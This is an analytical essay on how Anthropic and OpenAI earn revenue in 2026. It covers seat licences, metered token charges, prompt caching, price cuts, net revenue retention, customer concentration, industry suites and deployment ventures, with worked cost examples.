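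Fixed fees brought in up to $6.9 billion if Anthropic counts the extra usage with usage charges, and less if it counts the extra usage with subscriptions. Seats and consumer plans together therefore contributed at most 21%.

Employers' seats are probably the smaller part of that. Customers who spent less than $100,000 accounted for 26% of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September, or about $9.2 billion. There were roughly 40 million of them, so they paid an average of about $230 each over the year, or $19 a month. That is close to the price of one Pro plan, which suggests that most of them are individuals. Large employers add little through seats. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If it paid $20 a month for each, the seats would bring in $113 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Premium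 Team seats make this estimate uncertain, since a small firm can easily spend several thousand dollars a year on them.

Subscriptions have held up better than the shift in pricing might suggest. Usage charges were about $13.1 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Subtracting that from the half-year and nine-month totals gives the split for the third quarter.

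| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $3.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Usage charges | $13.1 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Subscriptions' share | 20% | 22% |

Anthropic earned more from subscriptions in three months than in the previous six, and subscriptions' share of revenue rose slightly even though usage charges also grew fast. Price cuts explain some of the rise in share. If the $600 million that Anthropic says it lost to the cuts would all have come from usage charges, subscriptions' share without the cuts would have been about 21%. The rest of the rise is only about a percentage point, and part of that could be rounding. Still, there is no sign in these figures that subscriptions are declining.

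When a flat-fee enterprise customer renews on Anthropic's new plan, most of what it pays will presumably move from subscriptions to usage charges in Anthropic's accounts, even if its employees work exactly as before.

### Will AI reduce the number of seats?

A more basic argument against relying on seats is that if AI does part of people's work, employers will need fewer people and therefore fewer seats. On this view, a company that charges per seat for AI undermines its own revenue by improving its product.

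If a customer-service department of 100 people has seats at $20 a month each, and AI lets 60 people do the same work, the seller loses $800 a month. It would have to raise the price to about $33 a seat to make up for it. If each employee costs $6,000 a month, the employer saves $240,000 a month. A seat licence therefore reduces the seller's income just as its product becomes most valuable. A usage charge avoids this because income rises with the amount of work the model takes over, however many employees remain.

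Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, expects AI subscriptions to disappear as customers move to usage-based pricing. Rolfes expects this because customers are running more agents, which take more steps and use more tokens per task. A customer can run an agent overnight without buying another seat.

The argument about shrinking headcount is strongest for established software companies that already sell a seat to nearly every office worker, because their seat numbers can only follow employment. AI seats are far from that point, with Copilot on only one in thirty of Microsoft's commercial seats. Microsoft could lose 40% of its commercial seats and still sell as many Copilot seats as before if the share with Copilot rose from 3.3% to 5.6%. For some years, then, the number of AI seats will probably depend more on how many employers buy them than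 on how many staff those employers have. The argument also assumes that a firm whose staff become more productive will cut jobs, but some firms will do more work with the same staff.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gets most of its income from business seats. If Anthropic lost 40% of all its subscription revenue, including consumer plans, its total revenue would fall by about 8%, little more than a month's growth at the pace of late summer and autumn. If OpenAI lost 40% of its business seats, its revenue would fall by about 5%, on the February estimate. Losses on this scale would threaten a valuation that rested on seat licences, but investors in these two companies are mainly betting on usage.

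### What sellers get from seats

Anthropic still charges for seats on a plan where it meters every token, partly because the income from seats is predictable, even if it is small. Enterprise customers pay for their seats a year at a time. Those who signed up online can add seats during the year but can't remove any.

Usage charges can be far more erratic. In June an AI consultant claimed that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). That mistake would add $6 billion to a run rate based on that month, and the customer would presumably avoid repeating it. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of usage costs.

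Anthropic is now trying to make its usage revenue more like seat revenue. Kahn reports that it offers lower token rates to enterprise customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. The research firm Forrester advises customers to resist long contracts.

Seats also lead to usage. An employee who has Claude on their computer can start with a few questions and later hand it whole tasks. Anthropic encourages usage among small customers by matching a team's seat fees, up to $500 a month, with credits for building its own software on Claude. For example, a team with three standard and two premium seats pays $260 a month on annual billing and receives $260 a month in credits. Anthropic would be unlikely to offer this much if it saw seat fees as its main income from these customers.

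On the enterprise plan, administrators can see statistics that encourage them to raise spending limits: how many people a limit has locked out, how many working days have been lost to the limits that month, and how much time the heaviest users have spent at their limit. Raising the limits also raises Anthropic's revenue.

### Unused seats and renewals

Employers often buy more seats than their staff use. On a flat-fee plan, unused seats are the most profitable, because the developer collects the fee without paying for any computing. That profit lasts until the employer checks who has been using the product and renews fewer seats.

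An idle seat on Anthropic's enterprise plan brings in only its $20 fee. Developers on the plan clearly use the product a lot, but the average of less than $75 for everyone else is consistent with many of them hardly using it. For example, if two people in a group of ten each spend $300 a month on usage and the other eight each spend $10, the average is $68. With the $20 seat fees, their employer pays $880 a month. It could drop the eight light users' seats and lose very little, but Anthropic would lose $240 a month, just over a quarter of what the group brings in.

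There is little evidence yet on how many seats employers renew. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites Anthropic's reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that last year's customers now spend about nine times what they spent then. But that figure combines seats with usage, so a customer that halved its seats would still raise it if its developers used ten times as many tokens.

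Annual Team plans sold just after Anthropic's price cut in January 2026 come up for renewal in early 2027. Enterprise customers on the older flat-fee plans face a harder decision, because renewing means accepting usage charges. If many of them use their seats like the 100-person firm above, their bills could more than double unless they set tight spending limits or give up seats.

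## Estimating what usage charges bring in

A count of users is little help in estimating usage charges, which supply 79% of Anthropic's revenue, because one user can spend many times as much as another. The calculation is

usage revenue = tokens used × average price per token

Outsiders can look up list prices, but the average price customers pay also depends on which models they choose, how much of their input repeats earlier input, and what discounts they negotiate.

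### A metered bill

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent running on this model to fix a bug in a large program. The agent works in steps, such as reading a file, making a change or running a test, and at each step the model processes the whole history of the task again. If the agent takes 40 steps with an average history of 50,000 tokens, it reads 2 million tokens in total. If it writes 2,500 tokens per step, it writes 100,000. Before discounts, the task costs $8 for input and $2 for output, or $10 in total. One such task every working day costs about $210 a month, compared with $20 for a basic seat.

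Most of those 2 million tokens are repeats, and Anthropic charges much less for them if the customer uses prompt caching. The first time the model reads a passage, the customer pays $5 per million tokens, a quarter more than the normal price, and Anthropic stores the processed text for five minutes. Each later reading costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the normal price. If nine-tenths of the input comes from the cache, the bill falls by two-thirds.

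| | No caching | Nine-tenths of input from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000,000 tokens at $4: $8.00 | 200,000 tokens at $5: $1.00 |
| Cached input | – | 1,800,000 tokens at $0.20: $0.36 |
| Output | 100,000 tokens at $20: $2.00 | 100,000 tokens at $20: $2.00 |
| One task | $10.00 | $3.36 |
| 21 working days | $210 | $71 |

Anthropic also halves both prices for batch jobs, where the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. That would suit a firm sorting a million old invoices, but it is little use for a coding agent, which needs each answer before it can take the next step.

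Customers who run agents on Anthropic's servers pay a session fee of $0.08 per hour, charged only while the agent is working. One hour would add less than 1% to the $10 bill. Customers can also keep the processing in the United States, which adds 10%, or use a faster version of Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much.

The choice of model can matter more than any of these. With the same number of tokens and no caching, the task would cost $25 on Claude Fable 5.1, $5 on Sonnet 5.5 and $2.50 on Haiku 4.5. A customer whose work is simple enough for Haiku can cut its Opus bill by three-quarters without leaving Anthropic.

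### From one bill to a company's revenue

Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per user each month, according to Morph. At the cached price above, $200 pays for about three tasks every working day, a believable number for a developer who uses an agent regularly.

Anthropic's usage charges came to about $13.2 billion in the third quarter, or $4.4 billion a month. It would take 22 million developers spending $200 a month each to produce that much. More likely, a large part of the money comes from software companies that build Claude into their own products and from a minority of very heavy users. The top 5% of users on the Enterprise plan spend about $1,500 a month each, according to *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026). Five of them bring in as much as 100 colleagues who spend $75 a month each, and the average for people who don't use Claude Code is less than $75.

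OpenAI doesn't publish its usage revenue, but its programming interface was handling 15 billion tokens a minute in March, or about 7,900 trillion a year. At Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million, those tokens would have brought in $32 billion a year, more than the entire company's annualized revenue of $22.8 billion at the time. Business customers supplied perhaps $9.5 billion of the company's revenue, and if standard seats accounted for $2.7 billion of that, usage brought in at most $6.8 billion, or about 86 cents per million tokens. The cached task above costs $1.60 per million tokens and the uncached one $4.76. An estimate based on a top model's list price would therefore have been several times too high, presumably because OpenAI's customers were using a lot of cached input and cheap models.

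### What a price cut does to revenue

Since revenue is volume times price, a price cut raises revenue only if usage grows by more than enough to make up for it. After a cut of a fraction *c*, usage has to grow by

*c* / (1 − *c*)

for revenue to stay the same. As with seats, a 20% cut needs 25% more volume. If the price falls by two-thirds, usage has to triple.

Anthropic has made both large and small price cuts. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Prices fell to $5 and $25 with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then by another fifth with Opus 5.5. The latest cut was larger for customers who use caching, because the price of reading from the cache fell by 60%. The cached task in the table would have cost $4.65 on Opus 5 and costs 28% less on Opus 5.5. Customers would need to run 38% more such tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue unchanged.

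What customers pay for a task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token. Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic has used a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same text can produce a different number of tokens and a different bill. A better model may also finish a task in fewer steps. Armstrong quotes Anthropic as claiming that every release cuts the cost per task by 25% to 45%. If so, customers have to give Claude 33% to 82% more work after each release to keep revenue level.

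Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its third-quarter revenue by $600 million. This figure includes both "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions" and contractual discounts, according to the passage quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It implies that the average price fell by about 3.4%, while usage grew by about 52%.

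Usage grew by more than enough to offset the price cuts, but it might have grown nearly as much without them. The cuts raised revenue only if they caused more than 3.4% of the third quarter's usage, and Anthropic's estimate doesn't cover whether they did. Even if the cuts raised revenue, Anthropic had to pay for the computing behind the extra usage.

The $600 million probably reflects little of the price cut on Opus 5.5. Armstrong expects the next set of results to show whether that model restored growth, which suggests it arrived too late to affect the third quarter much. The revenue lost to the cut, and any gained from extra usage, should appear mostly in the fourth quarter.

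Armstrong thinks cheaper AI increases total spending, an example of the Jevons paradox, and points out that Anthropic's quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% after the Opus 4.5 price cut. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so the lower price may explain only part of the increase. Anthropic cut prices again in the third quarter of 2026 and growth slowed sharply, so price cuts evidently don't guarantee faster growth. When rivals are cutting prices too, a company may have to cut its own just to keep its customers.

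### Last year's customers spend nine times as much

Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that last year's customers, as a group, now spend about nine times what they spent then. Suppose a company had three customers a year ago, each spending $100. One has left, one still spends $100 and one now spends $500. Their total spending has risen from $300 to $600, so retention is 200%. Customers who joined during the year don't count.

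According to Armstrong, the median retention for public software companies is 110%, and the highest reported is 189%, by the data company Snowflake in late 2019. In June, before Anthropic had published any figure, PitchBook (2026), a private-markets research firm, estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

The comparison with other companies is rough, because Anthropic counts only what it calls qualified customers and leaves out Pro and Max subscribers. Still, the figure suggests that most of its growth came from existing customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. If four-fifths of that came from qualified customers, and those customers spent nine times as much a year later, they accounted for about $10 billion of the $17 billion it recorded that quarter.

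Growth like this cannot continue for long. If all of Anthropic's customers multiplied their spending by nine again, its annualized revenue would go from $68 billion to about $610 billion in a year, and to $5.5 trillion the year after. Revenue has recently grown about 7% a month, which would multiply it by 2.25 over a year. Even if existing customers accounted for all of that growth, retention would be only about 225%. That would still beat Snowflake's record, but an investor who used 900% in a forecast would be assuming that an extraordinary year was typical.

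Retention is also an average, so it can stay very high while many customers leave, as long as the others increase their spending enough. A customer that ran a small trial in September 2025 and gave Claude to every developer in 2026 could have multiplied its bill by a hundred, but it can't repeat that increase.

### How easily customers can leave

Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can end their contracts with little or no notice. Harrison Rolfes, the analyst Morningstar interviewed, describes the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

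Customers also move quickly to new models. Versions released in the previous six months produced more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Armstrong compares the business to Hollywood, where a studio is only as good as its next film, and describes models as assets with a half-life of six months. This goes a little too far if it implies that revenue disappears that fast, since a customer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is still paying Anthropic. That switch is probably easy, but moving to a rival can be easy too. According to Sacra, many companies already use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them when a new release changes which is better for a task. One disappointing release could therefore cost Anthropic a lot of revenue within months.

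### Dependence on large customers

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September. They spent $26.1 billion in total, an average of $2.2 million each, which made up 74% of Anthropic's revenue. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million, according to Rijo. The 10,000 or so customers who spent between $100,000 and $1 million can't have spent more than $10 billion together, so at least $16 billion, or 46% of revenue, came from the roughly 1,900 who spent over $1 million.

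Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion, though none supplied more than 10%. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them. They supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Their share fell because other customers' spending grew faster. The five largest still increased their own spending, from an average of about $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half to $3.6 billion in the third quarter.

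If all five had halved their spending in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost $1.8 billion, about a third of that quarter's growth. Anthropic could absorb that while growing this fast, but the loss would be much harder to make up if growth had already slowed.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms. It may record a customer's payments as revenue before it detects a violation and cuts off access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't identify these customers. Armstrong describes them as mostly AI labs that distill Claude, meaning they train their own models on its output.

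Anthropic improved its detection and enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink. It also warned that banned customers can return through replacement accounts and that better monitoring may uncover more violations. The estimate could therefore rise even as enforcement improves.

The stricter enforcement explains little of the third-quarter slowdown. If these customers had supplied 7% of revenue in the second quarter and none in the third, revenue from everyone else would have grown by 58%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

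Investors should not subtract the full 5% to 7% from future revenue either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) explains that Anthropic did not forecast losing all this business. Some customers may change how they use Claude and stay. Losing customers whose violation was distillation may even be good for Anthropic, because they were using Claude to build a competitor.

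### Companies run out of budget

For a long time, most employees used AI through flat-fee subscriptions or small trials with a spending limit, so their employers rarely noticed the cost of tokens. 赵's *企业AI账单失控* explains that this changed when companies gave agents to all their staff. Axios reported that by June 2026, Sam Altman was calling corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

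The best-known case is the ride-hailing company Uber, which gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and used up its 2026 budget for AI tools in four months. The tools cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. Huxiu's *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026) estimates the four-month total at $24 million, assuming 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. Uber hasn't published the figure. At that rate, the tools would cost $72 million a year, about 2% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025, so Uber could afford them even though it had budgeted too little.

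Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, with the option of applying for more (江瀚视野, 2026, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*). The cap is high enough that it mainly restrains the heaviest users. If all 6,000 engineers reached it on just one tool, Uber would spend $108 million a year, 50% more than before.

Meta and the telecoms company AT&T also capped their employees' AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), and Walmart ended unlimited use of AI tools for making spreadsheets and presentations. In October, a leaked memo from the consulting firm Accenture described central funding for Claude of $29 per person per month, with anything above that charged to a project. Some of its staff had been spending up to $1,000 a month. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit, according to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026).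 Under the arrangement in the memo, staff can still spend more, but someone has to approve it and find a project to pay for it.

The consultant's story of a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month calls for more caution. Anthropic's revenue averaged $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter, so the unnamed client, which had set no usage limits, would have accidentally supplied about 13% of a typical month's revenue.

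Companies that sell AI, or the chips it runs on, reply that customers spend more because the models do more useful work. On this view, the overruns happened because demand was higher than finance departments expected. Usage at Uber offers some support for this. Every month, 95% of its engineers used AI coding tools, compared with 20% to 40% for typical business software, and AI wrote 70% of the code they submitted.

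High usage is weaker evidence when employers reward it. Uber and Amazon ranked employees by how much AI they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) and 江瀚视野. Employees who want to climb a leaderboard have a reason to use tokens even when their work doesn't need them. Some of Anthropic's growth in early 2026 may have come from such usage, and Amazon and Meta have since dropped their leaderboards.

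The third-quarter results are better evidence for the sellers. Uber, Meta and AT&T had introduced caps by mid-June, yet Anthropic's usage charges from July to September were as large as in the first half of the year. Spending by other customers, and on other uses at the same companies, more than made up for whatever the caps saved.

Uber's later experience is less encouraging for AI companies. By August it had cut its AI costs even though its usage had jumped (Mills, 2026, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*). The amount of useful work was apparently still increasing, but Uber had found cheaper ways to do it.

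## Judging industry suites and installation services

A customer that buys only tokens can shop around for cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic now also sell industry suites and the services of engineers who build the models into a customer's own systems, both of which are harder to replace. Most of what customers pay for a suite reaches the developer as seat fees and usage charges, so an investor who adds suites as a separate line to an estimate of seat and usage revenue will probably count the same money twice.

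### What a suite adds to a general model

Suppose a bank's analyst wants to compare a takeover target with similar companies. With a general assistant, the analyst exports figures from a data service, pastes them in, describes the bank's preferred layout and then checks every number against its source. A finance suite fetches and cites the figures, follows prepared steps for such comparisons, and puts the result into the bank's slide template. The bank also gets a record of where each figure came from, contract terms on how the developer handles the bank's data, and help training its staff.

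The connections mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model query other software. The prepared steps usually come as plugins, which are packages of instructions and tools for a particular job.

Anthropic moved into finance early, launching Claude for Financial Services in July 2025. The product was available only to enterprise customers and included six weeks of training, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Financial Services to Power Data-Driven Decisions*. VentureBeat's *Financial firms get a purpose built Claude* describes it as essentially a special version of the ordinary enterprise plan. In May 2026 Anthropic added ten agent templates for jobs such as preparing pitchbooks, checking new clients' identities and closing the monthly accounts, according to Markets Media's *Anthropic Introduces Agents for Financial Services* (2026).

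OpenAI followed in September with ChatGPT for Financial Services, which it developed with the bank Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore. The suite has about 50 connections and built-in data from four providers, including PitchBook (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). Anthropic's customers need their own licences from the data providers, according to its help page *Get started with Claude for Financial Services*. OpenAI presumably pays for the data it includes, so its suite may earn a lower margin unless the price covers that cost.

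Anthropic released its first legal plugin in February 2026. In May it added 12 more for different practice areas, along with more than 20 connections to legal software, according to LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026). OpenAI introduced Astra for Law in September, combining its GPT-6 Astra model with settings, tools and context for legal work. It offers the product to both law firms and legal software companies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026).

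Both developers launched health-care versions in January 2026. Compliance terms matter most here, because an American hospital can't share patient records with a software supplier unless a contract binds the supplier to federal privacy rules. Claude for Healthcare adds connections to Medicare's coverage rules and to the diagnosis codes that hospitals use. ChatGPT for Healthcare adds cited medical research and templates for documents such as discharge summaries.

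### What customers pay for a suite

Neither developer publishes a price for its finance suite.

| Suite | What a customer needs | Published fee for the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Financial Services | A contract through Anthropic's sales staff or Amazon's marketplace, and data licences | None |
| ChatGPT for Financial Services | A ChatGPT Enterprise account and OpenAI's approval | None |
| Claude's legal plugins and connections | Any paid Claude plan | No extra fee |
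| Astra for Law | A contract with OpenAI, or access through its programming interface | None |

Anthropic's legal tools are the clearest case. Anthropic opened them to every existing paying customer, according to Quartz (2026), so a law firm that already has Claude pays more only if its lawyers use it more. OpenAI's finance suite similarly ties spending to usage. Users choose low, medium or high effort for each task, and higher effort uses more tokens and costs more.

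Only the additional usage counts as income from the suite. Suppose a firm's 100 lawyers each use $50 of tokens a month, and the legal plugins raise this to $75. The firm's annual bill rises from $60,000 to $90,000. A developer could truthfully describe the firm as a $90,000 customer of its legal suite, but the plugins brought in only $30,000 of that.

Outsiders can't make this subtraction for either company. Anthropic's filing divides revenue into subscriptions and usage charges, so any revenue from a suite is included in one of those categories. OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly accounts.

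The valuations of specialist firms give some idea of how much a suite could be worth. Investors valued Harvey, which sells an AI assistant to law firms, at $11 billion in March 2026 and its Swedish rival Legora at $5.6 billion, according to YesPress' *AI Legal Tech Players Compared* (2026). By October, LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) put combined valuations in legal AI at $20 billion. That is about 1% of Anthropic's $2.1 trillion valuation, so Anthropic's share price would barely move if it took over all of that business and investors valued it just as highly. A suite could also serve other fields and reach firms that never bought a specialist product, but it would take a great many fields of this size to justify much of Anthropic's valuation.

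### Engineers inside the customer's business

Many companies have access to a model but don't know what to do with it. Developers and consulting firms send them forward deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation and build systems for it. An OpenAI engagement usually starts with a study of where AI would help most. The customer's managers and the engineers then choose a few processes, and the engineers connect the model to the company's data, tools and controls, test the result and put it into daily use. 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI typically places one to five engineers with a customer for a few months to several years.

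In May 2026, one week apart, both developers announced ventures with investment firms to do this work on a larger scale. Anthropic announced its venture first, on 4 May, with the private-equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), the venture serves mid-sized companies such as community banks and regional health systems, which lack the staff to do the work themselves. In July Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the venture's name, Ode with Anthropic, and said it was built around Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May.

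OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May, with 19 investment firms, consultancies and other partners. It agreed at the same time to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A second purchase, Northslope, took the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

Neither developer's announcement gives the full financial terms, so the table also uses press reports of the developers' own contributions, from The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* and Small's *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (2026). The number of engineers at Ode comes from Parekh's *Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (2026).

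| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | More than $4 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Developer's own contribution | $500 million, with an option to add up to $1.5 billion | About $300 million |
| Control | OpenAI owns a majority | Standalone company |
| Engineers | Hundreds | About 160 |

Because of this difference in control, two equally successful ventures could add very different amounts to the developers' reported revenue. A company normally reports all the revenue of a business it controls, even if outsiders own part of it. OpenAI would therefore record everything that the Deployment Company's customers pay. If Anthropic's stake in Ode matches its share of the funding, it owns about a fifth. Anthropic would then record only a share of Ode's profit or loss, plus whatever Ode and its customers pay for Claude.

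The "$10 billion" in press reports about an OpenAI joint venture is the venture's valuation. In March, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) reported a pre-money valuation of roughly $10 billion and an investment of about $4 billion from private-equity firms. On those terms, the firms would own about 29% of the venture.

### OpenAI's guaranteed return

OpenAI reportedly promised its private-equity partners 17.5% a year for five years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026). OpenAI's own announcement doesn't mention this. A 17.5% return on $4 billion is $700 million a year. If the venture compounds the return instead of paying it out, the investors are owed almost $9 billion after five years.

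The venture is unlikely to earn $700 million a year from engineers' fees. At an operating margin of 15%, typical of a large consulting firm, it would need $4.7 billion in annual revenue. If customers paid $500,000 a year for each engineer, it would need about 9,300 engineers, but it has hundreds. If OpenAI has to cover the shortfall, the arrangement is closer to an expensive loan than to an ordinary sale of shares.

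The venture may still be worthwhile for OpenAI because its partners own or back more than 2,000 businesses. If each spent $1 million a year on OpenAI's models, the total would be $2 billion, or 4% of the company's September run rate. But some would buy because their owners have a stake in the venture, and those sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales to unconnected companies. An investor should want to know whether those businesses keep buying after the five years are up.

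### A dollar of services and a dollar of software

The accounts of listed companies show how much less profitable services are than software. In its 2025 financial year, Accenture had a gross margin of about 32%, meaning it kept about 32 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of the work. Its operating margin, the share left after all running costs, was about 15%. Microsoft's gross margin that year was about 69%, and its operating margin was about 46%.

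| | Services, at Accenture's margins | Software, at Microsoft's margins |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Direct costs | $0.68 | $0.31 |
| Gross profit | $0.32 | $0.69 |
| Other running costs | $0.17 | $0.23 |
| Operating profit | $0.15 | $0.46 |

A dollar of services revenue therefore produces about a third as much operating profit as a dollar of software revenue. Investors currently pay about $31 for each dollar of OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue. That price would be 67 times operating profit if the revenue came from software at Microsoft's margin, and more than 200 times if it came from services at Accenture's margin. Usage charges have a different margin from either because of computing costs.

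Services are also hard to expand quickly. Microsoft can sell another million copies of Word without hiring many more people, but a firm that sells engineers' time has to find more engineers. Accenture's revenue per employee was about $90,000 in 2025, compared with about $1.2 million at Microsoft. Even at $500,000 per engineer, an extra $1 billion of services revenue would require 2,000 more engineers. AI may let each engineer do more, but customers will then expect to pay for fewer hours.

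At that assumed rate, Ode's 160 engineers would bring in $80 million a year. If OpenAI's venture has 500 engineers, it would bring in $250 million a year, or half a per cent of OpenAI's September run rate. Fees this size are too small to affect a trillion-dollar valuation.

Developers may still gain from services if the systems their engineers build keep using tokens after the engineers leave. If each of Ode's engineers completes one system a year, and each system uses $500,000 of Claude a year, the first year's systems would add $80 million to Anthropic's annual usage revenue. After five years, the same number of engineers would have raised that to $400 million a year, if customers kept all of the systems. In Goldman Sachs' press release about the venture, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, described the shortage of skilled people to install AI as "one of the most significant bottlenecks"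 to its adoption.

Software companies have long accepted low profits on installation for this reason. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, spent about $2.4 billion to earn $2.2 billion from professional services in the year to January 2025, while its subscriptions had a gross margin of about 83%. An AI developer could do the same. Suppose it charges $1 million for an installation that costs $1.1 million. If the customer then spends $500,000 a year on tokens and the developer keeps 40% of that after computing costs, it recovers the $100,000 loss in six months.

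This only works if the installation caused the spending. The Deployment Company planned to prioritize businesses with long-standing ties to OpenAI, according to 赵, and these customers were the most likely to increase their usage anyway. A fair test would compare their spending with that of similar customers who were not sent engineers, and neither developer has published one.

### Consulting partners

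Consulting firms already do much of the installation work for the largest companies. Anthropic's partner network includes Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. OpenAI has put $150 million into its own network, which includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain have also invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company.

When a consulting firm does the installation, it pays the engineers and keeps the fee, while the developer collects the usage charges. The developer gives up low-margin revenue but avoids most of the hiring, and this arrangement is usually better for its valuation.

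The drawback of relying on consultants is that they can recommend another developer's model. Accenture works with both developers, and many of its clients will want to be able to switch between them. A developer's own engineers have no reason to make switching easy, which may be part of why developers want them as well.

Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's venture, Ode, as direct competition for the big consulting firms. Anthropic says Ode adds to its partners' work, with partners serving the largest companies and Ode the mid-sized ones. That division may not last, since Parekh says Ode plans to sell well beyond the companies its investors own. A consulting firm that loses a few contracts to Ode could start to favour OpenAI.

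### Access, paid use and results

The estimate of $113 million a year for Deloitte's 470,000 Claude seats leaves out usage. If every employee with a seat also used $75 of tokens a month, a little above the average for enterprise users who don't write code, Deloitte would pay another $423 million a year. If only a tenth of them did and the rest used none, it would pay another $42 million. Deloitte could therefore pay a total of $155 million or $536 million for the same number of seats, before any partner discount. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

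Microsoft has released better data on use, from its test of a contract-review tool in Word between April and October 2026. More than 1,800 people used the tool to make nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten, according to *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (Ambrogi, 2026). The share kept seems encouraging, but people made no more than about 55 edits each on average in six months, or two a week, and a lawyer can easily make more changes than that to a single contract. Some people presumably joined late or tried the tool once, so regular users did more.

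One detailed account of an installation comes from the Spanish bank BBVA. Its staff had worked for months on an AI tool to analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer then showed them a different design, in which some agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. The improvement is large, and the team's earlier work without OpenAI's help provides a baseline. But BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company and has an interest in its success. A tool that is wrong one time in five also still needs people to check it. The account includes no figures for money saved or for what the bank now pays OpenAI.

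AI companies choose which customer statements they publish, and these don't always concern the product on sale. On Anthropic's *Claude for financial services* page, the bank Citi praises Claude for its role in a platform for software developers. Citi may well be a valuable customer, but it could use Claude this way without a finance suite. Counting all of a bank's spending as suite income would overstate the suite's success.

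### Competing with customers

Many specialist software firms build their products on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so when either company launches a suite for lawyers, it starts to compete with its own customers. Shares in listed legal-software companies fell sharply when Anthropic released its first legal plugin in February, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI performs early testing of Skills in ChatGPT* (2026).

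Spellbook, which makes software that drafts and edits contracts inside Microsoft Word, is a small example of how a customer can respond to an industry suite. It reportedly moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal appeared.

The cost of such a reaction depends on how many end users the suite wins. A specialist firm with 1,000 users might spend $20 per user on Claude each month, giving Anthropic $20,000. If Anthropic then launches a suite that earns it $40 a month from each user who switches, and the specialist moves everyone who stays to another developer's model, Anthropic has to win 500 of the 1,000 users to get back to $20,000. If the specialist stays with Claude, Anthropic gains $20 a month from each user who switches.

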